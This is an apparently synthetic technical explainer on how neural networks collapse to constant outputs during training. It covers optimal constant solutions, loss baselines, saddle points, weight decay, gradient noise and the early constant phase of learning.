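# How Neural Networks Collapse to Constant Outputs During Training

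## What it means for a network to collapse to a constant

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers that takes an input x, such as an image or a sentence, and computes an output f(x), such as a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts the numbers to make the outputs suit the inputs. Sometimes training instead produces a network whose output no longer depends on the input. For example, a digit classifier might assign every image the same ten probabilities, or a language model might answer "1" to every mathematics problem. This failure is called constant-output collapse. It has several unrelated causes, and it is easy to miss because on many tasks a constant output is still correct for most inputs.

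### The parts of a training run

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights, which here include biases, the constants that a layer adds whatever its input. Before training, software sets most weights to small random values, and this starting state is called the initialisation. A loss function measures how far an output f(x) lies from the target y that the training data pair with x. Training lowers the average loss in small steps. At each step, the network computes outputs for a batch of examples, and the software computes their loss and the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each weight. The software then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that scales with a setting called the learning rate. Calvin University's *MNIST with PyTorch*, a course notebook on classifying handwritten digits, implements this loop in five lines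 of code. Engineers usually save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints.

Each layer of a network computes a vector of numbers for an input, called the input's representation at that layer. In a typical classifier, the last layer multiplies the final representation h(x) by a matrix W and adds a bias vector b. The softmax function then turns the scores Wh(x) + b into probabilities that sum to 1.

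### An exact definition and a usable one

A network has collapsed exactly if there is one finite vector c such that f(x) = c for every input x. Outputs need not agree to the last decimal place for the failure to be complete, however, so a usable definition compares two spreads. Let f̄ be the average output over a set of inputs and ȳ the average target, and take the ratio

ρ = average of ‖f(x) − f̄‖² ÷ average of ‖y − ȳ‖².

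The numerator is the variance of the outputs across inputs, and the denominator is the variance of the targets. Collapse is approximate when ρ is close to zero. The denominator provides the scale needed to judge whether outputs are nearly constant. Predictions that differ by a thousand euros are nearly constant if the targets are house prices, but not if they are grocery bills. For a classifier, y is a vector with a 1 at the correct label and 0 elsewhere, and f(x) is the vector of probabilities.

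"Every input" should mean every input of the kind the network was trained to handle, and the ratio ρ is a fair test only over those inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text networks on eight datasets, then fed them inputs less and less like the training data. The outputs tended to drift towards a single constant. There were exceptions, as deliberately deceptive digit images and face photographs with one kind of pixel noise pushed the outputs further away from it. A sound network can therefore look collapsed when tested on inputs unlike its training data.

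### The best constant under each loss

Not all constants are equally bad. Kang and colleagues gave the name *optimal constant solution* to the single output that minimises the average training loss when the network may not use the input:

c* = the c that minimises (1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ),

where L is the loss and y₁ to y_N are the training targets. The inputs do not appear in the formula, so c* depends only on the targets and on the choice of loss.

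Take squared error first. The average loss at a constant c is (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − c)², and its derivative with respect to c is −(2/N) Σ (yᵢ − c). That is zero only when c is the mean ȳ. Writing each error as (yᵢ − ȳ) + (ȳ − c) and expanding the square makes the cross terms cancel, which leaves

average loss at c = Var(y) + (c − ȳ)².

*REFINE* (2026), a paper on encoding trajectories as vectors, proves the same identity for vector-valued targets and concludes that a collapsed network's squared error cannot be lower than the variance of the targets. The identity's second term measures how far the network's constant output is from the best constant.

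Under absolute error, the average loss for a constant output c is (1/N) Σ |yᵢ − c|. Raising c slightly increases the error on every target below c and reduces the error on every target above it by the same amount. The slope is therefore the number of targets below c minus the number above, divided by N, and the loss stops falling where the two counts balance, which is at the median. With an even number of targets, any value between the middle two does equally well. The targets 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13 have a mean of 4 and a median of 2, so two networks that collapse on the same data can settle on different constants if they were trained with different losses.

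Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is −ln q for an example when the network gives the correct label probability q. If class k makes up a fraction pₖ of the data and the network always gives it probability qₖ, the average loss is −Σ pₖ ln qₖ. The qₖ must sum to 1, and minimizing the loss with a Lagrange multiplier λ for that condition gives pₖ/qₖ = λ for every class. Both sets of numbers sum to 1, so λ = 1 and qₖ = pₖ. The best constant output is therefore the class frequencies, and its loss is −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, the entropy of the labels. Any other constant output increases the loss by Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), which is never negative. As Kang and colleagues point out, many different score vectors produce this one distribution, since adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A network's raw scores can therefore rise and fall together while its probabilities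 stay constant.

### Baseline numbers

We can use the cross-entropy derivation to compute a loss and an accuracy before training starts. The accuracies below assume that the network always predicts a single most probable class.

| Labels | Best constant output | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 equal classes | 0.1 each | ln 10 = 2.303 | 10% |
| 1,000 equal classes | 0.001 each | ln 1,000 = 6.908 | 0.1% |
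| 2 classes, 50/50 | 0.5 and 0.5 | ln 2 = 0.693 | 50% |
| 2 classes, 90/10 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.325 | 90% |
| 2 classes, 99/1 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.056 | 99% |

Collapse is easy to notice with ten equal classes, because 10% accuracy looks like failure and practitioners recognise a loss of 2.303. It is harder to notice in the 90/10 task. A network that starts by giving both classes equal probability has a loss of 0.693. If it learns only the class frequencies, the loss falls by more than half, to 0.325, and accuracy reaches 90%. The curves look like those of a successful run, yet the network never identifies a member of the rare class. The digit classifier in Calvin University's notebook, which trained on 800 images and clearly worked, had a validation loss of 0.500 and an accuracy of 87.0% at epoch 10 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The collapsed binary classifier beats it on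 both figures, so a loss is hard to interpret without the constant baseline for its own task.

Accuracy also may not show which constant output a network has collapsed to. Suppose a ten-class network gives probability 0.91 to the digit 3 and 0.01 to each of the others, whatever the image. Its accuracy on balanced data is still 10%, but its loss is 4.15, compared with a baseline of 2.303 for the best constant output. A network may therefore have collapsed even if its loss is stuck well above the baseline.

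Andrej Karpathy's 2019 essay *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* uses these baselines as routine checks. A well-initialised classifier with n classes should start at a loss of −ln(1/n), so a loss of 2.303 is normal at step 0 of a ten-class run but a bad sign after thousands of steps. The essay also recommends initialising the final bias near the best constant. If the targets average 50, the bias should start at 50; if negatives outnumber positives ten to one, it should give a predicted probability of 0.1. Otherwise, training mostly adjusts the bias during the first iterations. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that networks go through a constant-output phase early in ordinary training, before they begin to distinguish between inputs. Karpathy also suggests training once with every input set to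 zero. If training on the real inputs gives no better results, the network is extracting no information from them.

In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to reconstruct sparse inputs of 1,000 numbers through a bottleneck of two. With 40,000 training examples, the network did slightly worse than a predictor that always returned the training mean, with a loss of 0.993247 against 0.992437. Without that comparison, the test error could suggest that the network had begun to learn the structure of the data, because it peaked at 500 examples and then fell as the training set grew. The loss alone does not establish that the network's outputs were constant, which requires measuring how much they vary.

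### Output, representation and final answer

A network can become constant at different depths. *REFINE* calls a representation collapsed if the encoder, the part of the network that computes it, returns the same vector c with probability 1 over the data. A constant representation forces a constant output, since every later layer receives the same vector (unless some path carries the input around the collapsed layer). But the output can also be constant while the representation h(x) varies. If the last matrix W is zero, for example, the classifier's scores equal b for every input. Retraining the last layer is enough to repair the network if the representations are intact, but it doesn't help if they have collapsed. In partial collapse, the representations still vary, but in fewer dimensions than the network has available.

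A network trained only to produce representations for other programs may have no labels, and so no class frequencies from which to compute a baseline. Whether the loss reveals a collapse then depends on the form of the loss. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) compares two cases. If the network must pick the right candidate out of B by comparing representations, a constant encoder can only guess, and its loss is ln B. If the network must predict its own representation of what comes next, a constant encoder predicts perfectly and reaches the global minimum. *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves a similar result to the second for a loss based on cosine similarity, and concludes that a small training loss is no evidence of a good representation.

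A language model can also collapse only in the part of its output that counts, such as the final answer in a long text. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights, by rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. After 1,200 steps on one problem set, it gave 1 as its final answer to every prompt. The words around that answer were incoherent and differed from prompt to prompt, so measuring the variety of the whole text would have missed the collapse. The definition still applies, but to g(f(x)) rather than f(x), where g extracts the final answer from a text.

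### Other phenomena with similar names

Despite its name, neural collapse is nearly the opposite of a collapsed representation. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers and continued past the point where they made almost no errors on the training data. The final representations of images from the same class drew together until they practically coincided with the class mean. Meanwhile, the class means spread out to equal distances from their common centre, with equal angles between them that were as wide as possible. For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means, measured from that centre, approaches −1/(C − 1), so with three classes the angle approaches 120 degrees.

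The total covariance of the representations is the sum of a within-class part and a between-class part, Σ_T = Σ_W + Σ_B. Σ_W goes to zero in both neural collapse and representation collapse, but Σ_B goes to zero only in representation collapse. Tracking only the variation within classes therefore doesn't distinguish an excellent fit to the training data from a total failure.

Papyan and colleagues credit neural collapse with better generalisation and robustness, but *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows several settings in which more collapse on the training data goes with worse test performance. Whether or not neural collapse helps, the network's output still depends on its input. This is also true of the counterpart for numerical targets, which Rangamani and Unal (2026) traced through several layers of trained networks in *Deep Neural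 Regression Collapse*. The representations shrink to about as many dimensions as the target has, which is not a defect if the task needs no more. In a network that estimates age from a photograph, the representations shrink to about one dimension, but the photographs remain spread out along it by age.

Model collapse happens across a succession of models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes a loop in which each new generative model trains partly or wholly on synthetic data from the one before. With each generation, rare patterns become rarer and common ones take their place. Each training run may go smoothly when judged on its own, since each model fits the data it receives. The paper also gives a limiting case related to constant-output collapse. If every generation of a language model trains only on synthetic text, all the probability ends up on one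 outcome, which is decided by chance. But this happens because the data narrows from one model to the next, so recordings of a single run would not show it.

Mode collapse is a failure of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns random noise z into samples G(z) and a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell those samples from real data. The generator may settle on only a few kinds of sample that pass as real, such as two of the ten digits. This is not usually constant-output collapse, because the output still varies. It becomes constant-output collapse in the extreme case where G(z) = c for all z, since the noise is the generator's input.

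Numerical divergence is a different failure from collapse. In an exercise from Calvin University's notebook, students look for a learning rate so high that the loss diverges or swings wildly. In a diverging run, the weights and the loss grow without settling, and the arithmetic may overflow until the software returns "not a number" for every input. That is also a constant output, so the definition of collapse requires c to be finite. A collapsed network computes ordinary numbers, and its loss is typically flat. Divergence can lead to collapse, since a single oversized step may leave a network whose output no longer responds to the input.

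### Two hard cases

Whether a constant output is a failure depends on the data. If a network is trained to predict the toss of a fair coin from a photograph of the person tossing it, the inputs carry no information about the targets, and the best prediction for new tosses is always 0.5, with a loss of 0.693. A network that always predicts 0.5 has still collapsed, because the definition describes only how the output depends on the input.

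For squared error the dependence on the data has an exact form. The variance of the targets splits into a part that the input explains and a part that it does not:

Var(y) = Var(E[y|x]) + E[Var(y|x)],

where E[y|x] is the average target for a given input. No predictor has a lower expected error than E[y|x] itself, and for that predictor the ratio ρ equals the explained share of the variance. If the inputs explain 2% of the variation in the targets, the ideal network has ρ = 0.02. It would look almost collapsed, and it would be right. There can be no universal threshold for ρ, then. A low value is evidence of failure only where a higher one was within reach.

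Nobody knows the explained share in advance, but a lower bound is easy to find. If any other model, even a straight-line fit, beats the constant baseline on held-out data, the inputs contain information that the collapsed network has missed. In his essay, Karpathy suggests a different test, training the network on as few as two examples until the loss reaches its minimum. A working network can memorise two distinct inputs even if their labels are random, but a network whose output no longer responds to its input cannot fit two different labels. This test distinguishes a broken network from uninformative data, but it can't show whether the data are inherently uninformative or were made so by a bug. If a bug has shuffled the labels against the images, for example, a constant is the right output for the corrupted dataset.

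The opposite case is a network that varies its output and is always wrong. A digit classifier could behave this way if a programming error shifted all its training labels up by one, so that it learned to call every 3 a 4 and every 9 a 0. Its accuracy would be 0%, below the 10% of a constant guess, and if it were confident its loss would be far above 2.303. It has not collapsed, because its outputs separate the ten digits perfectly. Subtracting one from each answer would fix it, while no relabelling could help a network that gives the same answer to everything. Another network might give confident answers that change from image to image but are unrelated to the digits shown. On balanced classes it would score about 10%, the same as a collapsed network, and only the spread of its outputs would distinguish the two.

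## Why training approaches a constant solution and when it stays there

A training run ends in constant-output collapse only if three conditions hold. The network must be able to represent a constant function, something must place its weights near a constant solution or drive them towards one, and the remaining training steps must not move them away.

The first premise holds for almost every network, since setting the last weight matrix W to zero leaves only the bias, which training can adjust to the best constant. Most networks that can represent a constant never collapse to one, so the other two premises must explain why a particular network does. Both depend on how the loss changes around the constant solution.

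### What kind of point the constant solution is

Gradient descent stops at a stationary point, a setting of the weights where the gradient of the loss is zero. Constant solutions are often stationary points, but training can leave some of them and not others.

Under some objectives that use no labels, the constant solution is a global minimum, meaning that no other setting of the weights has a lower loss. A better optimiser then only reaches it sooner, so preventing collapse requires changing the objective. If the constant solution is only a local minimum, its loss is lower than at nearby settings, but a better solution exists elsewhere. Small steps down the gradient cannot leave a local minimum.

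A constant solution can be a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A slight displacement in a falling direction grows with each step, so training usually leaves the saddle point, though this may take a long time. A constant solution can also lie in a region where the gradient is zero for all nearby parameter values, for example when all the units in a layer output zero for every input. Displacements do not grow there, so further training changes nothing.

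### A network with three weights

The prediction abx + c is about the smallest network that shows most of these cases. The input x is one number with mean 0 and variance 1, b is the weight into a single hidden unit, a is the weight out of it, and c is the bias. Let s be the covariance between x and the target y, and write u for the product ab. Half the mean squared error is then

L = ½Var(y) − su + ½u² + ½(c − ȳ)².

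The bias settles at the mean target ȳ whatever a and b do. The loss is lowest when u = s, and the output is constant when u = 0. Differentiating gives

∂L/∂a = −b(s − u) and ∂L/∂b = −a(s − u).

Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so both gradients are zero when a = b = 0. For positive s, this point is a saddle because raising a and b together from zero lowers the loss, while moving them in opposite directions raises it.

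With very small steps, gradient descent approximates gradient flow, a differential equation in which one unit of time corresponds to 1/η steps at learning rate η. If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and the slope u obeys

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

While u is small, it grows exponentially at rate 2s, and it levels off as it nears s. Starting from u₀, it reaches half its final value at time (1/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1). For s = 1, reaching u = 0.5 takes about 4.6 time units from u₀ = 0.0001 and 9.2 from u₀ = 0.00000001, or about 460 and 920 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

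The loss barely changes during this time, which is called a plateau. Halfway through the longer wait, u is still only about 0.0001, and the loss has completed 0.02% of its eventual drop. Someone who stopped the run there would see a collapsed network. A weak relation between input and target lengthens the plateau even more than a small initial u does. With s = 0.1 and u₀ = 0.0001, u needs 34.5 time units to reach half its final value.

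Training can also approach the same saddle from far away. Suppose s = 1 and training starts from a = 1 and b = −1, so that the slope has the wrong sign. Both weights then shrink towards zero at the same rate, and the network converges to the constant solution. If the weights differ even slightly in size, training comes close to the saddle but later leaves it on the side where u is positive. In both cases the gradient itself drives the network towards a constant output, because the slope has to pass through zero to change sign.

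### Networks with many units

A real network has thousands of hidden units, but small initial weights make them behave like a few. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding the Condensation of Neural Networks at Initial Training*, showed that the input weights of different units line up early in such training runs. With common activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, these weights settle on at most two opposite directions. The analysis assumes weights so small that the lowest-order term of the activation function dominates, and some experiments used learning rates as low as 0.00000001, far lower than usual.

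Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, analysed training that starts from small weights. Any stationary point of a narrow network reappears in every wider network of the same design, for instance when the added units have zero incoming and outgoing weights. A wide network therefore has a nested series of stationary points, at which it acts as though it had no units, one unit, two units and so on. Gradient flow also preserves certain relations between weights, so two units with identical weights stay identical, and in most designs a unit with all its weights at zero stays at zero. Training from small weights starts near the constant-zero saddle, moves close to a set of weights in which the network has one effective unit, and slows down at the next saddle, so the loss falls in steps separated by plateaus.

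A two-layer linear network learns the strongest input–output relations in its data first. The singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … of the covariance matrix between inputs and targets measure the strength of these relations, and the weights along the k-th relation grow in proportion to exp(sₖt), where t is training time. If the initial weights have size ε, then by the time the strongest relation has weights of order 1, the next one has weights of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). For ε = 0.0001 and s₂ half of s₁, that is about 0.01, so the network has learned the strongest relation and almost nothing of the others.

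Linear self-attention, a simplified form of the operation language models use to combine information across a text, leaves the first saddle differently. Near zero, the growth rate is quadratic in the weights, so the unit that starts largest grows faster than the rest. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t). The time to reach 0.5 is 1/v₀ − 2, or about 10,000 time units from 0.0001 and 100 million from 0.00000001. In the three-weight network, the same change in the starting value only doubled the wait. How much a small initialisation matters in practice therefore depends heavily on the architecture.

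Simulations agreed with two predictions of the theory. Adding units shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention, where having more units raises the chance that one of them is large, but had little effect in fully connected linear networks. Larger initial weights shortened the plateaus in both kinds of network.

The theory applies only if training starts near a set of weights with too few effective units for the task, and the path out of each saddle follows such a set. Large random initial weights violate the first condition, and small networks with tanh units violate the second because gradient flow does not preserve the set of their aligned weights. The analysis of the dynamics covers only two-layer networks and vanishingly small steps, although Zhang and colleagues saw similar stages in simulations of deeper networks. Within these limits, the theory explains why a network leaves a constant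 solution slowly, but not why it would stay there indefinitely.

### Which stationary points have a way out

A constant solution may be a saddle in one network and a local minimum in another, and the gradient is zero in both cases. *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (Wu, Şimşek and Ged, 2025) gives a test that distinguishes the two cases for networks with squared error and one hidden layer of ReLUs or similar units. A ReLU outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise.

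The test looks for what the paper calls escape neurons. In a network with one output, an escape neuron is a hidden unit whose output weight is zero and whose input weights can be moved slightly in a direction that gives the output weight a non-zero gradient without changing the loss to first order. The output weight can then grow, which lowers the loss. A direct calculation gives the same result in the three-weight network. While a = 0, moving b away from zero does not change the loss, but it gives a the gradient −bs, which is non-zero as long as the input and target are related.

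Wu and colleagues proved that a stationary point without escape neurons is a local minimum. For networks with a single output, they also proved the converse, that an escape neuron rules out a local minimum. From such a point, the loss falls in proportion to the square of the distance moved along the best escape direction, as it does at the saddle of the three-weight network. A dead unit, which outputs zero for every input, can never be an escape neuron. A ReLU network with a constant output of zero can therefore usually leave that state if all its weights are zero, but not if all its units are dead.

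One experiment shows these events in order. The network had 50 hidden ReLUs, five training examples and initial weights of about 0.000005. It trained for 500,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, and the loss went through three plateaus. The loss left the first at about epoch 42,000 and the second at about epoch 152,000. Each time, a group of active units with tiny weights grew as the loss dropped. The dead units' weights never changed. By the third plateau, no active units with tiny weights remained, and the network stayed there.

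The test does not depend on how training started, but the account of the stages assumes initial weights close to zero. That account also assumes gradient descent on all the data with no penalty on the weights. Ordinary training uses small batches of data and penalizes large weights, and either difference can make training stay at the constant solution.

### Weight decay

Weight decay is a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero, and engineers use it in most large training runs to limit overfitting. Adding ½k(a² + b²) to the loss of the three-weight network changes the equation for the slope to

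du/dt = 2u(s − u − k).

If k is less than s, the slope settles at s − k instead of s, and the approach is slower because small slopes now grow at rate 2(s − k). With s = 1 and k = 0.9, the slope ends at 0.1 and takes 34.5 time units to get halfway there from 0.0001. Once k reaches s, small slopes stop growing and every positive slope decays to zero, so the saddle has become a stable minimum.

*Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022) proves the general version for linear networks with one hidden layer and a single output. The global minimum has all weights at zero if and only if ‖E[xy]‖² ≤ γ_uγ_w, where γ_u and γ_w are the decay strengths of the two layers. In the three-weight network, this condition reduces to s ≤ k. A network without a hidden layer has no such threshold. If the prediction is wx + c with the same penalty on w, the best w is s/(1 + k), which shrinks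 as k rises but never reaches zero.

With two or more hidden layers, the constant solution is a local minimum for any positive amount of weight decay. If the slope is the product of three equal weights w, each weight obeys dw/dt = w²(s − w³) − kw. Near zero, the decay term kw is larger than the learning term sw² when w is below about k/s. With s = 1 and k = 0.01, weights that start below about 0.01 shrink to zero and larger ones grow. A network with one hidden layer and the same decay would leave the constant solution from any positive start and reach a slope of 0.99. In deeper networks, initialisation can therefore determine whether training learns anything, as well as how long learning takes. Ziyin and colleagues point out that common initialisation methods can start a network in the region where weights shrink to zero if the task's signal is weak enough.

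The theorems cover only linear networks, but the paper also reports an experiment on ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. Under strong enough weight decay, ResNet18's accuracy fell to that of a trivial model, while a linear model's accuracy never fell that low.

*Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2023) traces this collapse at a finite strength of decay to symmetries of the loss. Changing the sign of both a and b leaves abx + c unchanged for every input. The loss is therefore symmetric about a = b = 0, so its gradient with respect to a and b is zero there for each training example, and the data affect the loss only at second order in a and b. The weight-decay penalty is also second order, so a finite amount of it can outweigh the effect of the data. Ziyin proved that every mirror symmetry of this kind has a decay strength above which all minima lie on the mirror,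 the set of parameters that the symmetry leaves unchanged. Other symmetries lead to partial collapse. For example, swapping two hidden units leaves the output unchanged, and in the corresponding solution the two units are identical.

If symmetry causes the collapse, breaking it should help. Adding a fixed 0.1 to a in the three-weight network, so that the prediction is (a + 0.1)bx + c, gives b a non-zero gradient at a = b = 0. For s = k = 1, the loss is then lowest at a slope of about 0.14 instead of zero. The network still learns far too little, but its output depends on the input. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024) presents a method that removes all such discrete symmetries without knowing in advance what they are. It also names gradient noise as a second mechanism that produces the same loss of capacity, even without weight decay.

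### Gradient noise

Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random batch, so the step is the full gradient plus a random error. These errors can help training leave a saddle by moving the weights in a direction where the loss falls, but only if the errors persist at the saddle. At a = b = 0 every example's gradient is zero, so the full gradient and the errors are both zero. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023) named such saddles type II in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Near a type-II saddle, the noise multiplies the weights' distance from the saddle instead of adding to it.

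Repeatedly multiplying a number by random factors can shrink it even when the factors average more than 1. Suppose x is 1 or −1 with equal chance, and y is 0.8x or −0.6x with equal chance. Then xy is 0.8 or −0.6, and its mean, s, is 0.1. If c stays at zero and a and b share a small value w, a step on a single example multiplies w by about 1 + ηxy. At a learning rate of 1, this factor is 1.8 or 0.4. The mean factor is 1.10, so the average step enlarges w. But a typical run has about as many steps of each kind, and one of each multiplies w by 1.8 × 0.4 = 0.72, or about 0.85 per step.

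After 100 steps, the average of w over many runs has grown almost 14,000-fold, while the typical w has shrunk to 0.00000007 of its starting value. In any one run, w ends larger than it began only if at least 61 of the 100 steps enlarge it, which happens in fewer than 2% of runs. Those runs account for the growth of the average.

The outcome depends on the learning rate. The typical factor in the table is the square root of the absolute value of the product of the two factors.

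| Learning rate | Possible factors | Mean factor | Typical factor | Typical run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 or 0.94 | 1.01 | 1.008 | leaves zero slowly |
| 0.5 | 1.4 or 0.7 | 1.05 | 0.99 | shrinks slowly to zero |
| 1 | 1.8 or 0.4 | 1.10 | 0.85 | shrinks quickly to zero |
| 2.5 | 3 or −0.5 | 1.25 | 1.22 | moves away unstably |

Let h be the curvature of the loss along one direction for a randomly drawn example, which here is −xy. The same paper shows that the weight converges to zero in probability if and only if the average of ln|1 − ηh| is negative. Expanding the logarithm gives the approximate condition η > −2E[h]/E[h²], or η > 0.4 in the example. The exact range is 0.417 to 2.26. If a and b start unequal, their difference must also shrink, which lowers the upper limit to 1.84. Noise therefore holds a weight at zero only when the learning rate is large, but not so large that training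 becomes unstable.

An earlier paper, *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021), explains why this does not contradict proofs that stochastic gradient descent escapes from saddles. It constructs a case in which each step either sets the weight to zero or multiplies it by a number greater than 2, with equal probability. If that number is 3, the average weight grows by half at every step, yet after 20 steps the chance that the weight is not zero is less than one in a million. The loss has a local maximum at zero, where plain gradient descent would not stay. The known proofs of escape assume either that some noise remains at the saddle or that the learning rate falls towards zero during training, and neither holds here. The paper presents this as a worst case, not a description of typical training.

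Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, derived a continuous version that connects directly to the three-weight network, du/dt = 2u(s − u) with added noise of amplitude ζ. When u is small, its average grows at rate 2s + ηζ², but a typical u grows at rate 2s − ηζ². The typical slope therefore collapses to zero when s < ηζ²/2, so the network learns only those relations between input and target that are stronger than this threshold.

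The derivation assumes a two-layer linear network with standardised, uncorrelated inputs, layers of equal strength, initial weights already aligned with the data, and noise with a convenient structure. It also treats training as continuous rather than as discrete steps, so it does not capture the instability in the last row of the table. The paper's more general theorem does not require a linear network, but it gives only a sufficient condition for attraction, so a network that does not meet the condition may still collapse.

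### How far the noise results reach

Small experiments support the theory. In the type-II paper, Ziyin and colleagues trained a network with one hidden unit on 100 noisy data points, where the loss had two local minima and a saddle at zero. As they raised the learning rate, training moved from either minimum to the saddle and then diverged, at about the learning rates the theory predicted. In a network with 200 hidden units and noisy targets, the rank of a weight matrix dropped roughly at the predicted boundary, with both linear and tanh units. Results were similar with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight.

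Experiments on larger networks provide evidence of partial collapse. Chen and colleagues trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and counted the units in each layer that were neither close to zero nor near-copies of another unit. Larger learning rates generally left fewer of these units, as the theory predicts. Changing the batch size had irregular effects, although in theory larger batches should consistently weaken the attraction by reducing the noise. The networks could still classify images, and those that lost more units tended to have better test accuracy. Ziyin and colleagues likewise found that ResNets trained on deliberately mislabelled images generalised best near the boundary of collapse when the label noise was strong. These experiments show that gradient noise can remove units from a working network, but not that it can make a large network's output constant.

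The type-II paper suggests one route to a more complete failure. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, often fail to train if the learning rate is high from the start, so engineers usually raise it gradually over the first steps. Almost all networks begin near a type-II saddle, and a low learning rate keeps the noise small relative to the signal as they move away from it. This explanation fits the theory, but Ziyin and colleagues offer it only as a possibility and did not test it on transformers.

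Lowering the learning rate later can make the constant solution repelling again, but it does not immediately restore weights that have shrunk toward zero. Chen and colleagues trained image classifiers at a learning rate of 0.1 for different lengths of time before dropping it to 0.01. The longer the first phase lasted, the fewer independent units remained at the drop, even though the training loss had long stopped changing. In their linear model, the delay matters because a weight takes longer to grow back the closer it has come to zero. If noise has reduced u to 0.00000001 in the three-weight network with s = 1, the slope needs 9.2 time units to reach 0.5 once the noise is negligible, or 920 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. If training ended 500 steps after the drop, the network's output would still be practically constant.

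## The constant phase that ordinary training passes through

Healthy training runs also produce constant outputs for a while. Rubruck and colleagues found that networks learn the optimal constant solution before their outputs begin to depend on the input. A network in this phase is still learning rather than stuck, and the theory of linear networks explains why it tends to learn the constant part of the task first.

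### Why the constant comes first

Modes are the input–output relations that a two-layer linear network learns in order of strength when it starts from small weights. If the inputs and targets share the same patterns of similarity, the strength a of each mode follows

a(t) = (s/d) ÷ [1 + (s/(d·a₀) − 1)·e^(−2st)].

Here t is training time, a₀ is the mode's strength at initialisation, s is its singular value, and d is the mean square of the inputs along the mode's input pattern. The mode grows exponentially at rate 2s, then levels off at s/d. The slope u in the three-weight network followed this curve with d = 1.

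An input bias, which enters before the hidden layer, acts like an extra input that equals 1 for every example, so it strengthens the pattern that all examples share. Rubruck and colleagues showed that it raises the squared singular value of this constant pattern in the inputs by one. This increase is present from the first step even if the bias starts at zero, because it comes from the extra input and not from the weight attached to it.

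Two images and two labels are enough to show the effect. The images are coded as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their targets have the same codes. The data contain two modes, a constant mode for what the images share and another for how they differ. Without a bias, each mode has a squared strength of 0.5 in the inputs and 0.5 in the targets. A mode's singular value s is the square root of the product of these two numbers, so both modes have s = 0.5 and grow together. An input bias raises the constant mode's squared strength in the inputs from 0.5 to 1.5, which raises its s to 0.87 and leaves the other mode's at 0.5. With a₀ = 0.00001 for both modes, training with the bias proceeds as follows.

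| Time | Constant mode learned | Difference mode learned | Score for the correct label | Score for the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | under 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 95% | 3% | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 12 | 100% | 62% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 100% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

At time 8 the network gives both images almost the same two scores, each close to the best constant of 0.5. Without the bias, the score for the wrong label stays at zero while the score for the correct label rises from 0 to 1. That network also starts with a nearly constant output, because its small weights make every score close to zero, but it never moves to the best constant.

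The advantage of the constant mode grows with the number of examples. It is 1.7 times as fast as the other mode in this example, and would be three times as fast with eight images coded in the same way.

Rubruck and colleagues proved that the constant mode has the largest singular value if every pair of examples has positive similarity, in both inputs and targets, and every example has the same total similarity to the dataset. Real data meet the second condition only roughly, so the theorem explains a tendency in ordinary networks but doesn't guarantee it.

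A bias in the output layer learns the mean target even faster than an input bias does. An input bias grows slowly at first because its gradient passes through the small weights of the next layer, whereas an output bias adds directly to the output. On its own, an output bias approaches the mean target as 1 − e^(−t), so it gets halfway in 0.69 time units however small the initial weights are. With an input bias, the constant mode in the two-image example takes 6.3 time units to get halfway.

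### Signs of the phase in networks and people

Rubruck and colleagues used a task with eight inputs, each with three correct labels, one at each level of a hierarchy. More inputs share a label at the top level than at the bottom. The researchers trained linear networks on abstract codes for the inputs, and convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, on eight classes of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They looked for three signs of the constant phase.

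One sign of this phase is that, early in training, an output unit's activation rose by the same amount for every input. Activations for different inputs diverged only later.

The constant phase also produces a particular pattern of errors. For labels that do not apply to an input, the researchers computed a correct-rejection score, which is 1 if the network outputs zero for those labels and falls as the outputs rise. If a label applies to half the inputs, the best constant output for it is 0.5, and so is its correct-rejection score. For a label that applies to one input in eight, the best constant is 0.125 and the score is 0.875. A network that has learned only the constant should therefore produce most of its false positives on common labels. Linear and convolutional networks with biases both approached the predicted scores at each level of the hierarchy. Linear networks without biases learned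 the same task without this pattern, so learning the hierarchy does not always produce it.

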